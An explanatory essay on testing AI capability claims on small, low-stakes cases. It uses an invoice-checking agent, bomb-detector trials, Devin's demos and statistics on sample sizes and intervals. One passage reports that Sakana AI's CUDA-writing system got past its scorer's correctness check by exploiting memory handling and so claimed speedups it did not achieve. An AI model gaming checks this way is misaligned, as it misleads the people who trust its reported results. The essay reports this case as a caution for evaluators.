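# Testing a claimed capability on small, low-stakes cases before relying on it

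## What does it mean to claim a capability, and what can a small test of it show?

A capability claim is a statement that a system can do a given kind of task, under given conditions, at a given rate of success. Vendors make such claims about their products, users make them about tools they like, and AI systems produce them about themselves when asked. Before relying on a claim, a person can run a spot check, a test on a few cases where failure would do little harm. Spot checks are common and easy to run, but how much they show depends a good deal on the claim being tested.

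Suppose a vendor tells a firm that its AI agent (a language model that can open files and take actions in other software) can reconcile supplier invoices, meaning that it can match each invoice against what the firm ordered and point out any discrepancies. The bookkeeper tests the agent on ten invoices from last year, all paid and closed, and it gets all ten right. The test takes an afternoon and puts no money at risk. The bookkeeper now has to decide whether to hand over this month's invoices.

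### Three meanings of "can"

The vendor might mean only that the agent has reconciled an invoice correctly at least once. One success proves this, as long as the agent did the work and didn't find the bookkeeper's old notes in the same folder. Failures don't disprove it, since the next attempt might succeed. This at-least-once claim is of little use to a firm with 400 invoices a month, but people who test models for harmful capabilities take it seriously, because even a single success at, say, designing a new toxin may be too many.

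More likely the vendor means that the agent succeeds at a stated rate on a stated range of cases, such as 98% of the firm's domestic invoices. No single result settles a claim like that. The evidence for it is the proportion of invoices the agent gets right in a sample that resembles the ones it will meet in use. If the bookkeeper chose the ten test invoices because they were short and legible, the result is evidence only about short, legible invoices. Even if the ten were chosen fairly, they are a small sample, and an agent that gets 90% of invoices right will pass all ten about 35% of the time.

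Another claim is that the agent succeeds on every case in the range. One failure refutes this claim, but no run of successes proves it unless the tester works through the entire range or has some proof about how the system behaves. Ten passes make it unlikely that the agent fails half the time, but an agent that fails on one invoice in fifty could easily pass all ten.

People can easily move from one of these claims to another without noticing. A polished demonstration is evidence that a product can do the task at least once, the sales material gives a success rate, and a customer who stops checking the output is acting as if the product works every time.

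Average accuracy also cannot separate an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random equally often, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. One of their measures, outcome consistency, can. The tester runs each task several times, takes the success rate p on that task, computes (2p − 1)², and averages the result over all tasks. Suppose two invoice agents both succeed 80% of the time. Agent A always handles eight of the ten invoices and always fails on the two in foreign currency, so p is 1 or 0 on every task and its consistency is 1. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on each invoice, so its consistency is 0.6², or 0.36. The firm can use agent A by keeping foreign-currency invoices away from it, but agent B might fail on any invoice. Consistency is no substitute for accuracy, because an agent that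 fails every time also scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

### What it is to have a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) draw on the philosophy of human abilities to define a capability. Roughly, a model has the capability to do X if it would reliably succeed at X when it "tried". The full definition adds that this need only hold under some suitable set of background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt and the settings for generating text.

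"Reliably" excludes flukes. A program that prints random words will eventually print the right answer to any question, but that doesn't show it knows anything. "Tried" is in quotation marks because the definition doesn't depend on the model having intentions. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for it, which is that the output should change when the substance of the task changes and stay the same when only the phrasing changes. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for 23 plus 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct. If the user changes 23 to 24, it still outputs 57, so it wasn't adding. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) use a related idea in *Just aware enough*, where they describe abilities as "multi-track dispositions to succeed", meaning tendencies that show up across many kinds of situation.

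The clause about suitable conditions makes the definition broad. A model could have the capability to reconcile invoices under a prompt that nobody at the firm would think to write. The firm needs a narrower ability, to succeed reliably under the conditions it will actually use, and Harding and Sharadin allow for such deployment-specific abilities. A model can even have this narrower ability without the general one. For example, an agent that had only memorised the correct treatment of the firm's 60 recurring invoices would succeed until the firm received an invoice from a new supplier.

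Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) suggest a more formal version in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*: f|A ≈ g, read as "model f has capability g over domain A". f is what the model does with an input, g is a function that performs the task correctly, and A is the set of inputs the claim covers. In their example, g is addition, which applies to all real numbers, while A might be only the integers. For the firm, f is the agent, g gives the verdicts of a faultless bookkeeper, and A might be "domestic invoices of up to five pages".

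The notation is useful mostly because whoever makes the claim has to name A. It also shows that the meaning of ≈ has to be specified. If it means agreement on every member of A, the speaker is making the every-case claim. If it means agreement on 98% of cases, the speaker still has to say how often each kind of case comes up, since agreement on 98% of last year's invoices may not mean agreement on 98% of next year's. Agreement on a single input gives the at-least-once claim. Anwar and colleagues also consider the claim that a model completely lacks a capability, which is the hardest claim to support by testing. They list it as an open question how anyone could prove an absence without trying the whole input space.

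### Competence and performance

Harding and Sharadin's definition relies on a distinction that cognitive scientists have used since the 1960s between competence, which is what a system can do under suitable conditions, and performance, which is what it does on one occasion. A tester observes performance and infers competence from it. The tester can therefore credit a system with competence it lacks or miss competence it has.

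A model can have a capability and still score badly on a test of it. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, gave a language model further training and saw its score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, fall by nearly half, to 25.14. When they read the outputs, they found that the model often produced the correct answer and then kept writing, because the extra training had omitted the signal that teaches a model where to stop. When they restored the signal and repeated the training on the same data, the model scored 66.44, higher than before the extra training. The retrained model is strictly a different model, so its score alone doesn't show what the low-scoring one could do. The correct answers in the low-scoring model's own output are better evidence. A capable system might fail a test for many other reasons, and Li and colleagues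 caution against treating any single failed item as a capability failure.

A model can also perform well without the competence. Harding and Sharadin recount the case of BERT, an early language model that scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Three shallow rules explained most of its success. One was to treat a conclusion as valid whenever it shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which the rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance dropped.

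### Matching the test to the claim

*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reduces checking a claim to three questions: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The brief separates things a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from abstractions such as intelligence. A good arithmetic score supports the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but provides very little support for the claim that it is intelligent. The brief's main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions, which companies often cite in support of much broader claims about reasoning. Those claims may be unsupported even if the benchmark is sound.

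Even a concrete job like reconciling invoices consists of several smaller jobs. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts from invented businesses, and asked for the journal entries (the individual debits and credits) and a final balance sheet. The best of the six got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. None of them is among the strongest models now on sale, so the scores are a poor guide to what a firm could buy today. The more lasting result is that a score could change greatly with the wording of the claim. DeepSeek Chat's own balance sheet was correct in 6.7% of cases. When the researchers ran the same model's journal entries through an ordinary ledger program, the balance sheet was correct in 47.3% of cases. So whether DeepSeek Chat "can do the books" depends on whether the model must add everything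 up itself or software does the adding.

Conditions matter as much as wording. Tumpati and colleagues also showed models where their reported totals disagreed with their own entries and gave them one chance to revise. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families. The same feedback made the smaller models worse at noticing contradictions between the documents, by 13 to 52 points. If a firm tests the agent with this feedback and then uses it without, or the reverse, it has tested a different claim from the one it relies on.

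How much the bookkeeper's test shows depends heavily on whether any of the ten old invoices was faulty. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-built agents, includes a task of screening supplier invoices and scores it on 60 of them. It gives 30% of the weight to the accuracy of the agent's decisions to flag or not flag each invoice, and another 30% to recall, the share of faulty invoices that the agent flagged. Recall is scored separately because an agent can make mostly correct decisions while missing every faulty invoice. If six of the 60 invoices were faulty, an agent that approved everything would make 54 correct decisions, or 90%, but have a recall of zero. That same agent would have got a perfect score on the bookkeeper's test if all ten invoices were clean.

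### How much one pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, quantifies this worry. It takes three inputs: how likely the claim seemed before the test, how often a capable system passes, and how often an incapable one does.

P(capable | pass) = P(pass | capable) × P(capable) ÷ P(pass)

The last term, P(pass), counts passes of both kinds, by capable and incapable systems. Suppose the bookkeeper starts out at 50%. Capable agents pass the test 90% of the time, and incapable ones pass it 30% of the time by some shortcut, such as approving everything. Capable agents that pass then make up 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 of all the possibilities, and incapable agents that pass make up 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Belief after a pass is 0.45 ÷ 0.60, or 75%. (After a failure it would be 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or 12.5%.)

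The best way to make a pass more informative is to lower the 30% pass rate among incapable agents. If the bookkeeper slips in some faulty invoices, so that incapable agents pass only 5% of the time, the same pass raises belief to about 95%. If incapable agents pass as often as capable ones, belief stays at 50% and the afternoon was wasted. Making the test harder for everyone doesn't help by itself, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, here three to one.

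Repeating the same test may not help. If a shortcut worked by luck, independently each time, a second pass would raise the belief that the agent is capable from 75% to 90%. But a shortcut like approving everything works on every batch of clean invoices. If 30% of incapable agents have such a shortcut and it never fails, all of them pass again, while one capable agent in ten fails the second test. Belief after two passes is then about 73%, slightly lower than after one.

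The starting figure also matters, and it is the least certain of the three. If the bookkeeper had started at 10%, the original test would have raised belief only to 25%. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that policymakers and scholars tend to assume that AI systems on the market work. They reviewed 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021, and their classification includes a category for falsified or overstated capabilities. A collection of failures can't show how often such claims are false, because it leaves out the systems that worked, but it is still a decent reason not to start at 95% on a vendor's word.

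### Low and high stakes

Whether 75% confidence is enough depends on how much harm a failure would do. Stakes are low when a mistake wastes a few minutes or a little money and someone can correct it. They are high when a single failure can cause serious or irreversible harm.

The stakes depend on how a capability is used, so the same operation can be low-stakes in one setting and high-stakes in another. Screening invoices means comparing records and flagging those that look wrong, and if an invoice is flagged by mistake, the bookkeeper has to make a phone call. Michigan's MIDAS algorithm did a similar job, looking for fraud in unemployment benefit claims, and Raji and colleagues recount that it falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. Brian Russell, one of the people it flagged, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

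How often a system fails is therefore a separate quantity from how badly it fails. Rabanser and colleagues estimate risk as the probability that an agent breaks a constraint multiplied by the average severity when it does. They keep that figure out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine on average. For the firm, 99% accuracy on 400 invoices a month means four mistakes, and whether that is tolerable depends on if the mistakes are misfiled receipts or payments to a fraudster.

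The bookkeeper kept the stakes of the test low by using closed invoices from last year. Somebody had already managed to sort those out, so the test left out any that were still in dispute.

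## How should a small test be designed so that a pass counts?

The bookkeeper's ten-invoice test was weak, mainly because an agent that approved everything could have passed. A better test might take a day instead of an afternoon. Most of the extra work comes before the test, when the bookkeeper decides what counts as a pass, which invoices to use, and how to hide the answers from the agent and its operator.

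### Writing down the claim and the pass mark

The tester should first write down the claim, including the cases and conditions it covers, and then the score that would support it. People who wait until they have seen the results can explain away almost any failure, as users of the GT200 did. The GT200 was a plastic grip with a swivelling antenna, which the British firm Global Technical sold as a detector of explosives and drugs. *Effectiveness of the GT200 Molecular Detector* (Mochán and Ramírez-Solís, 2013) reports the firm's claim that it could detect trillionths of a gram from up to 5 km away. The Thai army bought 757 of them, according to the Bangkok Post's *Government bombs out*.

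In late 2009, the GT200 detector missed a car bomb in southern Thailand that killed one person and injured dozens, according to Thai PBS World's *GT200*. In Isranews' *Army places full confidence in GT 200*, a Thai colonel blamed such failures on human error, saying a tired or untrained handler could make the detector go wrong. Nobody had said beforehand how rested a handler had to be, so any miss could be blamed on fatigue.

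The Mexican physicists Mochán and Ramírez-Solís prevented this kind of excuse when they tested a GT200 for a court case in 2011. They hid a sample of more than 1,600 stimulant capsules and four bullets in one of eight cardboard boxes in a disused ballroom. Before the test, two army operators inspected the room, decided where the boxes should stand, and signed a statement that the conditions were adequate and that the device should be able to find the sample. The physicists also fixed the number of searches in advance, at 20. With that many, a device that did no better than chance had less than one chance in 10,000 of succeeding more than half the time, and a device that worked 85% of the time had less than one chance in 10,000 of failing more than half the time.

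The operators still made excuses during the test, complaining about exhaustion, the stairs, and an envelope they thought smelled of marijuana. One suggested that the detector was picking out boxes next to the right one, but its manual gave an error of 2 metres, and the operators themselves had put the boxes about 6 metres apart.

The bookkeeper can do the same thing on one page. The vendor's claim might read: "The agent gives the right verdict on 98% of faulty invoices and 98% of clean ones, for domestic invoices of up to five pages, using the prompt and file access the firm will use every day." The test uses ten faulty invoices and ten clean ones, and the agent passes if it gets at least nine of each right. An agent as accurate as claimed would pass about 97% of the time. If the vendor thinks the scans are too blurry or the prompt is unfair, the vendor should say so before the test.

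### Choosing the cases

A vendor who chooses the test cases can pick ones the system has already handled. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as a fully autonomous software engineer, with a video of it completing a paid job from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Carl Brown, a programmer and YouTuber, checked the original job advertisement and the code. He found that the customer had instead asked for instructions for running a program on a cloud server, and that some of the errors Devin fixed on screen were in files it had written itself. Brown did the work in a little over half an hour. Even a flawless video would have shown only that Devin could succeed at least once, because viewers couldn't know how many other jobs Cognition had tried.

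Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), three developers at Answer.AI, a small research company, chose their own tasks instead. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* reports 20 attempts, of which 3 succeeded, 14 failed and 3 were inconclusive. The first task, moving data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet, went well, and so did a planet tracker that one of them requested from his phone. If they had stopped there, Devin would have had a perfect record. Later tasks that looked no harder went badly. Devin spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service doesn't support, and it invented features along the way.

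They could see no pattern that predicted which tasks would work. Their task table contains only weak evidence of one. All three successes were among the 11 tasks that involved new projects or research, and none of the nine tasks on existing code succeeded. But if three successes fell at random among 20 tasks, all three would land in that group of 11 about 14% of the time.

Cognition had published a result that would have prepared them for this. It reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software problems, or about three in 20. The two sets of tasks differ enough that the match may be luck, but the benchmark score still predicted the month's results better than the video did.

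Answer.AI's tasks were a good sample of its own work, which is what its developers needed. Several involved nbdev, a critical tool at the company for writing software in notebooks, and Devin struggled with it despite having the documentation. A firm that never uses nbdev might have seen fewer failures. The scoring was looser than a written pass mark would have allowed. Husain and colleagues counted some research on a chatbot as a success although its code wasn't fully correct, because the person who asked only wanted the general idea. They called the impossible deployment inconclusive, though someone testing whether Devin notices impossible requests would have called it a failure.

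The results come from an early version of the product and are weak evidence about the coding agents now on sale. Cognition, Devin's maker, reported in November 2025 that customers were accepting 67% of the code changes Devin proposed, up from 34% a year before. That figure is self-reported and covers work that customers chose to give Devin, so it can't be compared directly with 3 in 20.

The bookkeeper should draw the sample from the operational distribution, the mix of invoices the agent will handle in use. The simplest way is to number last year's invoices and pick some with a random number generator. The pool should include the long, smudged and disputed invoices, as long as somebody has since settled the right answer for each.

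However, if only 2% of the firm's invoices are faulty, a random sample of 20 will usually include none, so the bookkeeper should draw ten faulty and ten clean invoices and score the two groups separately. The bookkeeper then has to weight the scores by how common each kind of invoice is. Suppose the agent flags nine of the ten faulty invoices and wrongly flags one of the ten clean ones. At those rates, in a month with 8 faulty invoices and 392 clean ones, it would catch about 7 faults and raise about 39 false alarms, so more than four in five of its flags would be wrong.

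The cases should also be new to the system, but the tester should know the answers. Published test questions are risky because a model may have seen them and their solutions in training. Last year's invoices are private, but an agent that can open the ledger can look up which ones the firm paid in full. The bookkeeper can cut off that access and also make new faulty invoices by changing a quantity or a bank account number on clean ones. Invented faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so it is worth including both.

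### What guessing would score

A score means little until the tester knows the chance baseline, the score that guessing or some other method without the claimed capability would reach. The BBC's *Gary Bolton guilty of selling fake bomb detectors* reports that in 1999 a British army team that promoted exports tested the Mole, an earlier detector from the same maker as the GT200. The team found the device accurate about 30% of the time and concluded that it was unreliable. A 30% score would suggest a weak ability to detect if guessing scored 5%, but the device may detect nothing if guessing scored 25%.

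Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, ran a later test of the Mole in 2002, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Product alert mole programmable detection system*. The device found the explosive in 6 of 20 trials. *Double blind field evaluation mole programmable detection system* gives the baseline as about 5, the number expected from guessing.

The maker still sold the GT200. According to the BBC, army sales teams had shown such devices at arms fairs, and the army's export team had given the maker two letters recommending the GT200, though the team's engineers had never tested it. Thailand's army chief answered public doubts by staging a demonstration for the press.

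The Thai science ministry ran a proper test of a bomb detector on 14 February 2010. Reuters' *Government halts purchase of British-made bomb detector* (2010) describes a blind test with 20 trials, each with the explosive in one of four boxes. The operators found the right box 4 times. Someone guessing would find it 5 times on average, and would find it 4 or more times in about 77% of such tests. A detector that found the right box half the time would score 4 or lower in only about 0.6% of them.

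| Blind test | Chance of guessing right | Correct | Expected from guessing | Chance that guessing does at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole, United States, 2002 | 1 in 4 | 6 of 20 | 5 | 38% |
| GT200, Thailand, 2010 | 1 in 4 | 4 of 20 | 5 | 77% |
| GT200, Mexico, 2011 | 1 in 8 | 3 of 20 | 2.5 | 46% |

In Human Rights Watch's *Thailand stop using discredited explosives detector* (2010), the organisation's Asia director said that the government had found the GT200 worse than a roll of the dice. The trial doesn't show that, because the GT200's 4 hits were only one below the average for guessing, and someone guessing would get 4 or fewer about 41% of the time.

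The Thai government stopped buying GT200 detectors, but the armed forces kept using the ones they had. According to the Bangkok Post, the army reasoned that a GT200 was better than no safeguard at all. But a detector that performs no better than chance can easily be worse than nothing, because people act on its readings. Civil rights lawyers told Human Rights Watch that about 10% of the suspected insurgents arrested since 2007 were arrested on the basis of a GT200.

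The baseline for invoices depends on how the bookkeeper scores them. An agent that approves every invoice, or flags every one, gets 10 of 20 right but fails the written pass mark, which scores the two kinds separately. An agent that tosses a coin for each invoice would get at least nine of each kind right about once in 8,700 tests. Mediocre agents are harder to exclude. One that is right 80% of the time on both kinds would pass about 14% of the time, and only more invoices can lower that figure.

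Beating a coin toss may also be too low a bar. If a spreadsheet formula that compares the totals on the invoice and the order already catches eight of the ten faults, an agent that catches nine has given little evidence that it can read an invoice. The bookkeeper should run the formula on the same 20 invoices for comparison.

### Keeping the answers hidden

The Mexican test shows how much it matters whether the operator knows the answer. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís began with a round in which everyone, including the operator, watched a soldier hide the sample. The operator then walked along the boxes with the GT200 and found the sample all four times. The chance of guessing correctly four times is one in 4,096. Anyone who saw only this round would have had good statistical reasons to believe the device worked.

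For the main test, the physicists split the participants into a team that hid the sample and a team that searched for it, each with one soldier and one physicist. Three coin tosses decided which of eight boxes held the sample. The hiding team then left by one door and knocked on the waiting room, and the searching team went in by another door. The teams never met or spoke during a run, because three yes-or-no hints would have been enough to give the location away. The test was double-blind, since neither the operator nor the experimenter beside him knew where the sample was. The operators now found it in 3 of 20 searches. For comparison, they also picked a box by coin toss after each search, and those picks were right once.

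The blinding had one lapse. The first operator grew so tired that the physicists let the two soldiers swap roles every five searches, so each soldier learned how the earlier searches had gone. This probably didn't matter much, because each hiding place depended on fresh coin tosses and past results couldn't help anyone find the next one.

The physicists thought both soldiers fully believed in the device and were not cheating. They concluded that an operator can steer the antenna towards the expected spot without realizing it. A test therefore needs blinding even when the operator is honest.

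A person testing an AI system can steer it in a similar way. A bookkeeper who knows that invoice 7 is faulty may ask the agent to "look carefully at the quantities" on that one, or may ask "are you sure?" only after wrong answers, which gives the agent a second chance to get them right. To prevent this, a colleague can prepare the 20 files, shuffle them, and keep the answer key until the agent has finished, while whoever runs the agent uses the same wording every time.

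The files can also give away the answers. If the colleague made the faulty invoices by editing clean ones last night, those ten have a newer date than the rest, and an agent could pick them out without reading them. Saving all 20 again on the same day removes the clue.

### Checking the scorer

A test with good cases and hidden answers can still be marked wrongly. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system of language models that writes low-level programs for Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana said these programs ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a software library. It had published the code, and an outside user who reran some of it soon found that one program that was supposed to be much faster than the standard version was actually about three times slower.

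The fault was in the scoring software, which was supposed to check each program's output and then time it. Some programs got past the correctness check by exploiting how the software handled memory. A program that passes the check without doing the calculation can finish very quickly. Within days Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a way to cheat, and said it was strengthening the scoring software and revising its paper.

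An automatic scorer also needs testing, and a tester can spot-check it in a few minutes by giving it answers known to be wrong. The scorer should fail a program that does nothing and an invoice report with every verdict reversed. Surprisingly good results are another reason to check the scorer, ideally against a second one that shares no code with it.

Human scorers tend to see what they hope or expect to see. If the bookkeeper is comparing two agents, somebody else should remove the product names from the reports before the bookkeeper marks them. Where marking takes judgement, two people can mark the same answers independently and count how often they agree. Two people marking at random would also agree on some answers, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.

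### Right answers from the wrong rule

A system can also get the right answer by a method that will fail later. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for this in ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked three AI models for the rule as well as the finished grid. They judged whether each rule was the one the puzzle's designers intended, another rule that happened to fit the examples, or wrong. On a sample of the rules, pairs of judges agreed 84.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70.

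OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right when it received them as text, slightly more than the 73% that people got right when they saw them as pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude Sonnet 4 took the colours that appeared least often and returned the one with the second-smallest code number. This rule fitted every example and gave the right answer, though the code numbers were meant only as arbitrary labels.

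The models' stated rules seem to be a fair guide to what they did, since the finished grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined. The comparison with people is less certain, because about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. People would have solved about 54% of the puzzles in the intended way if all of those rules were unintended, which is no better than o3's roughly 55%, and about 68% if all were intended. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

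Scores can also understate a capability. When o3 received the grids as pictures and had programming tools, it produced the right grid for only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%, so it often identified the rule but failed to produce the right grid.

A user may not care that a system follows an unintended rule if the rule gives the right answer on every case the system will meet. But the rule may fail when the cases change, and a tester can check for this by changing them on purpose. Renumbering the colours in the puzzle above would leave the same colour in the middle, but Claude's rule could now pick a different one.

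The same method works on invoices. The bookkeeper can make two variants of one invoice. The first has a different layout and supplier name but the same figures, and the second is identical to the original except that the quantity no longer matches the order. Only the second should change the agent's verdict. This applies Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test, and it catches an agent that has learned to trust familiar suppliers or tidy formatting.

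### How people test in practice

Most people who try out AI models take only some of these steps. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 volunteers about "vibe-testing", informal testing with one's own prompts and impressions. Of these, 82% said they did it. The most common methods were trying tasks from their own work and comparing different models' answers side by side. When asked how they judged the answers, 92% named correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the output fitted their way of working. The researchers recruited through social media, and 94% of the respondents were AI specialists or other technical people, so the survey is weak evidence about the general public.

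These users choose their test cases rather well, because tasks from their own work are close to what they will use the model for, and the vendor had no part in selecting them. They also have a reason to test, since 86% had come across a model that felt very different from what they expected based on its benchmark scores. The weakest part of the practice is probably the lack of blinding, because someone who opens two products side by side knows which is which and may already have a favourite.

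Itzhak and colleagues also turned the practice into a repeatable procedure. They first analysed 40 public comparisons of models and concluded that users personalise both what they ask and how they judge the reply. Their software takes a short description of a user, such as a beginner learning Python, and rewrites standard programming problems to suit that person. A language model then compares two systems' answers from that person's point of view. Ordinary automatic tests check separately whether the code works.

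The formal version adds a control that informal testers lack. The software also rewrites each problem without tailoring it to any user, which shows whether a change in the result comes from personalisation or only from new wording. For the beginner, in a match between OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and its smaller GPT-OSS-20B, the win rate was 3% on the original problems, 6% on the neutral rewrites and 77% on the personalised ones, so personalisation changed which model was preferred. For an advanced user, personalising the problems lowered the win rate from 91% to 58% without changing the winner. Language models judged the answers on behalf of imagined users, so a firm that wanted to rely on such a result would still need to check some of the verdicts against those of its own staff.

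## How many trials are needed?

The bookkeeper's written test has ten faulty invoices and ten clean ones, too few to reliably exclude mediocre agents. The firm can use simple arithmetic to work out how many invoices it needs for any failure rate it would accept.

### A run of successes

If an agent fails on a fraction p of cases and each result is independent of the rest, it gets n cases in a row right with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 30% of the time has only a 2.8% chance of getting ten in a row right, so ten successes are good evidence that the failure rate is lower than that. They are very little evidence against a 10% failure rate, because an agent that fails 10% of the time still has the 35% chance of getting all ten right mentioned earlier.

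Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Successes without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Rule of three | Errors a month at that rate, on 400 invoices |
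|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 104 |
| 20 | 14% | 15% | 56 |
| 59 | 5% | 5.1% | 20 |
| 149 | 2% | 2.0% | 8 |
| 299 | 1% | 1.0% | 4 |

The bound is a worst case, and the agent may fail much less often. Twenty successes can't show whether it fails 14% of the time or 0.1% of the time.

The bookkeeper has to apply the table to each kind of invoice separately. An agent that gets all 20 right has caught only ten faulty invoices, so it might still miss up to 26% of those it sees later. If it makes one mistake in those ten, which the written pass mark allows, it might miss up to 39%.

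The vendor claimed 98% accuracy on both kinds of invoice, and the suggested sample size in the table is 149 of each. But an agent that fails 2% of the time would process 149 invoices without a mistake only about 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need to fail on fewer than one in 1,400 invoices. A test that allows no mistakes will therefore reject many good systems.

The solution is to allow a few failures and run more trials. Passing the test in any row below rules out a failure rate of 5% or more at the same 95% confidence.

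| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that an agent failing 1% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose the bookkeeper plans 59 trials, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 93 trials to try to meet the second row. An agent that fails 5% of the time now has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from about 5% to about 7.5%. That chance rises further if the bookkeeper is willing to keep extending the test.

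### When some trials fail

Most small tests end with a mixture of successes and failures. When Answer.AI tested Devin on 20 tasks, Devin succeeded at 3, or 15%. The exact 95% interval (the Clopper-Pearson interval) for its true success rate runs from about 3% to 38%. If the true rate were 3.2%, three or more successes would turn up in only 2.5% of such tests, and if it were 37.9%, three or fewer would turn up in only 2.5%.

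For 20 trials without a failure, statistical software will usually report an upper bound of 17% on the failure rate, while the table of unbroken successes gives 14%. They differ because the exact interval splits the 5% chance of error evenly between its two sides, while the table puts all of it on the upper side.

Most error bars on AI test scores come from a simpler formula. If s is the observed success rate, the 95% interval is s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n). The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Twenty results are too few for this approximation. With 3 successes in 20, the formula gives an interval from −0.6% to 31%, even though a success rate can't be negative. With 20 successes in 20, it gives 100% plus or minus zero.

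Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that testers should abandon these error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They drew 100 success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each rate they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. At 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the results, were also too narrow.

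The shortfall from 95% to 92.5% is an average over all success rates, and the formula does worst near 100%, where a buyer hopes the system will be. An agent that is right 98% of the time gets 20 out of 20 in about two-thirds of tests. In those tests, the error bar has zero width at 100% and misses the true rate. Across all tests of this agent, the "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate only about a third of the time.

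Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing the standard formula with either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a corrected version of that formula included in common statistical software. For 3 in 20, the Wilson interval is 5% to 36%. They consider the exact interval too cautious because it guarantees at least 95% coverage and usually exceeds that, which makes it wider. The extra width may be acceptable when someone is about to rely on the system. Bowyer and colleagues don't name a test size at which the standard formula becomes safe, since the better methods are just as easy to use and do no worse on large tests.

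### Starting from a prior belief

To find the probability that the agent is good enough, which a confidence interval doesn't give, the tester needs Bayes' rule and a starting belief, this time about every possible success rate instead of just "capable" or "incapable". A beta distribution is the convenient choice. It is a curve over the rates from 0 to 1, and its shape depends on two numbers. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so it treats every success rate as equally likely. To update it, the tester adds the number of successes to the first number and the number of failures to the second.

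After 3 successes and 17 failures, a Beta(1, 1) prior becomes Beta(4, 18). The middle 95% of that distribution covers success rates from about 5% to 36%, almost the same as Wilson's interval. After 20 successes and no failures, the same prior becomes Beta(21, 1). The failure rate then has a 95% probability of being below about 13%, and the next case has a 1 in 22 probability of failing.

A low bound on the failure rate can come almost entirely from a more confident prior rather than from the test. Suppose the bookkeeper believes the brochure and starts from Beta(99, 1), which has an average success rate of 99%. This is the same as starting from the flat prior and adding 98 successes that nobody observed. The 95% bound on the failure rate is 3.0% before the test and 2.5% after 20 real successes. A reader who saw only the 2.5% might think the test had provided strong evidence.

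For this reason Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors, so that the error bars depend only on the results. Their main simulation favoured the Bayesian method somewhat, because they drew the true success rates from the same flat distribution that the method assumes. When they simulated models that mostly did well or mostly did badly, the Bayesian method's coverage fell but was generally no worse than that of the standard formula.

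### Ten cases from one source

All of these calculations assume independent results. If the ten faulty invoices all come from one supplier, with the same layout and the same kind of mistake, an agent that can read one can probably read them all, so the bookkeeper learns only how the agent handles that supplier's invoices.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases from each source and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in results that lies between sources. ρ is 0 if the source makes no difference and 1 if all the cases from a source succeed or fail together. Dividing the total number of cases by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases.

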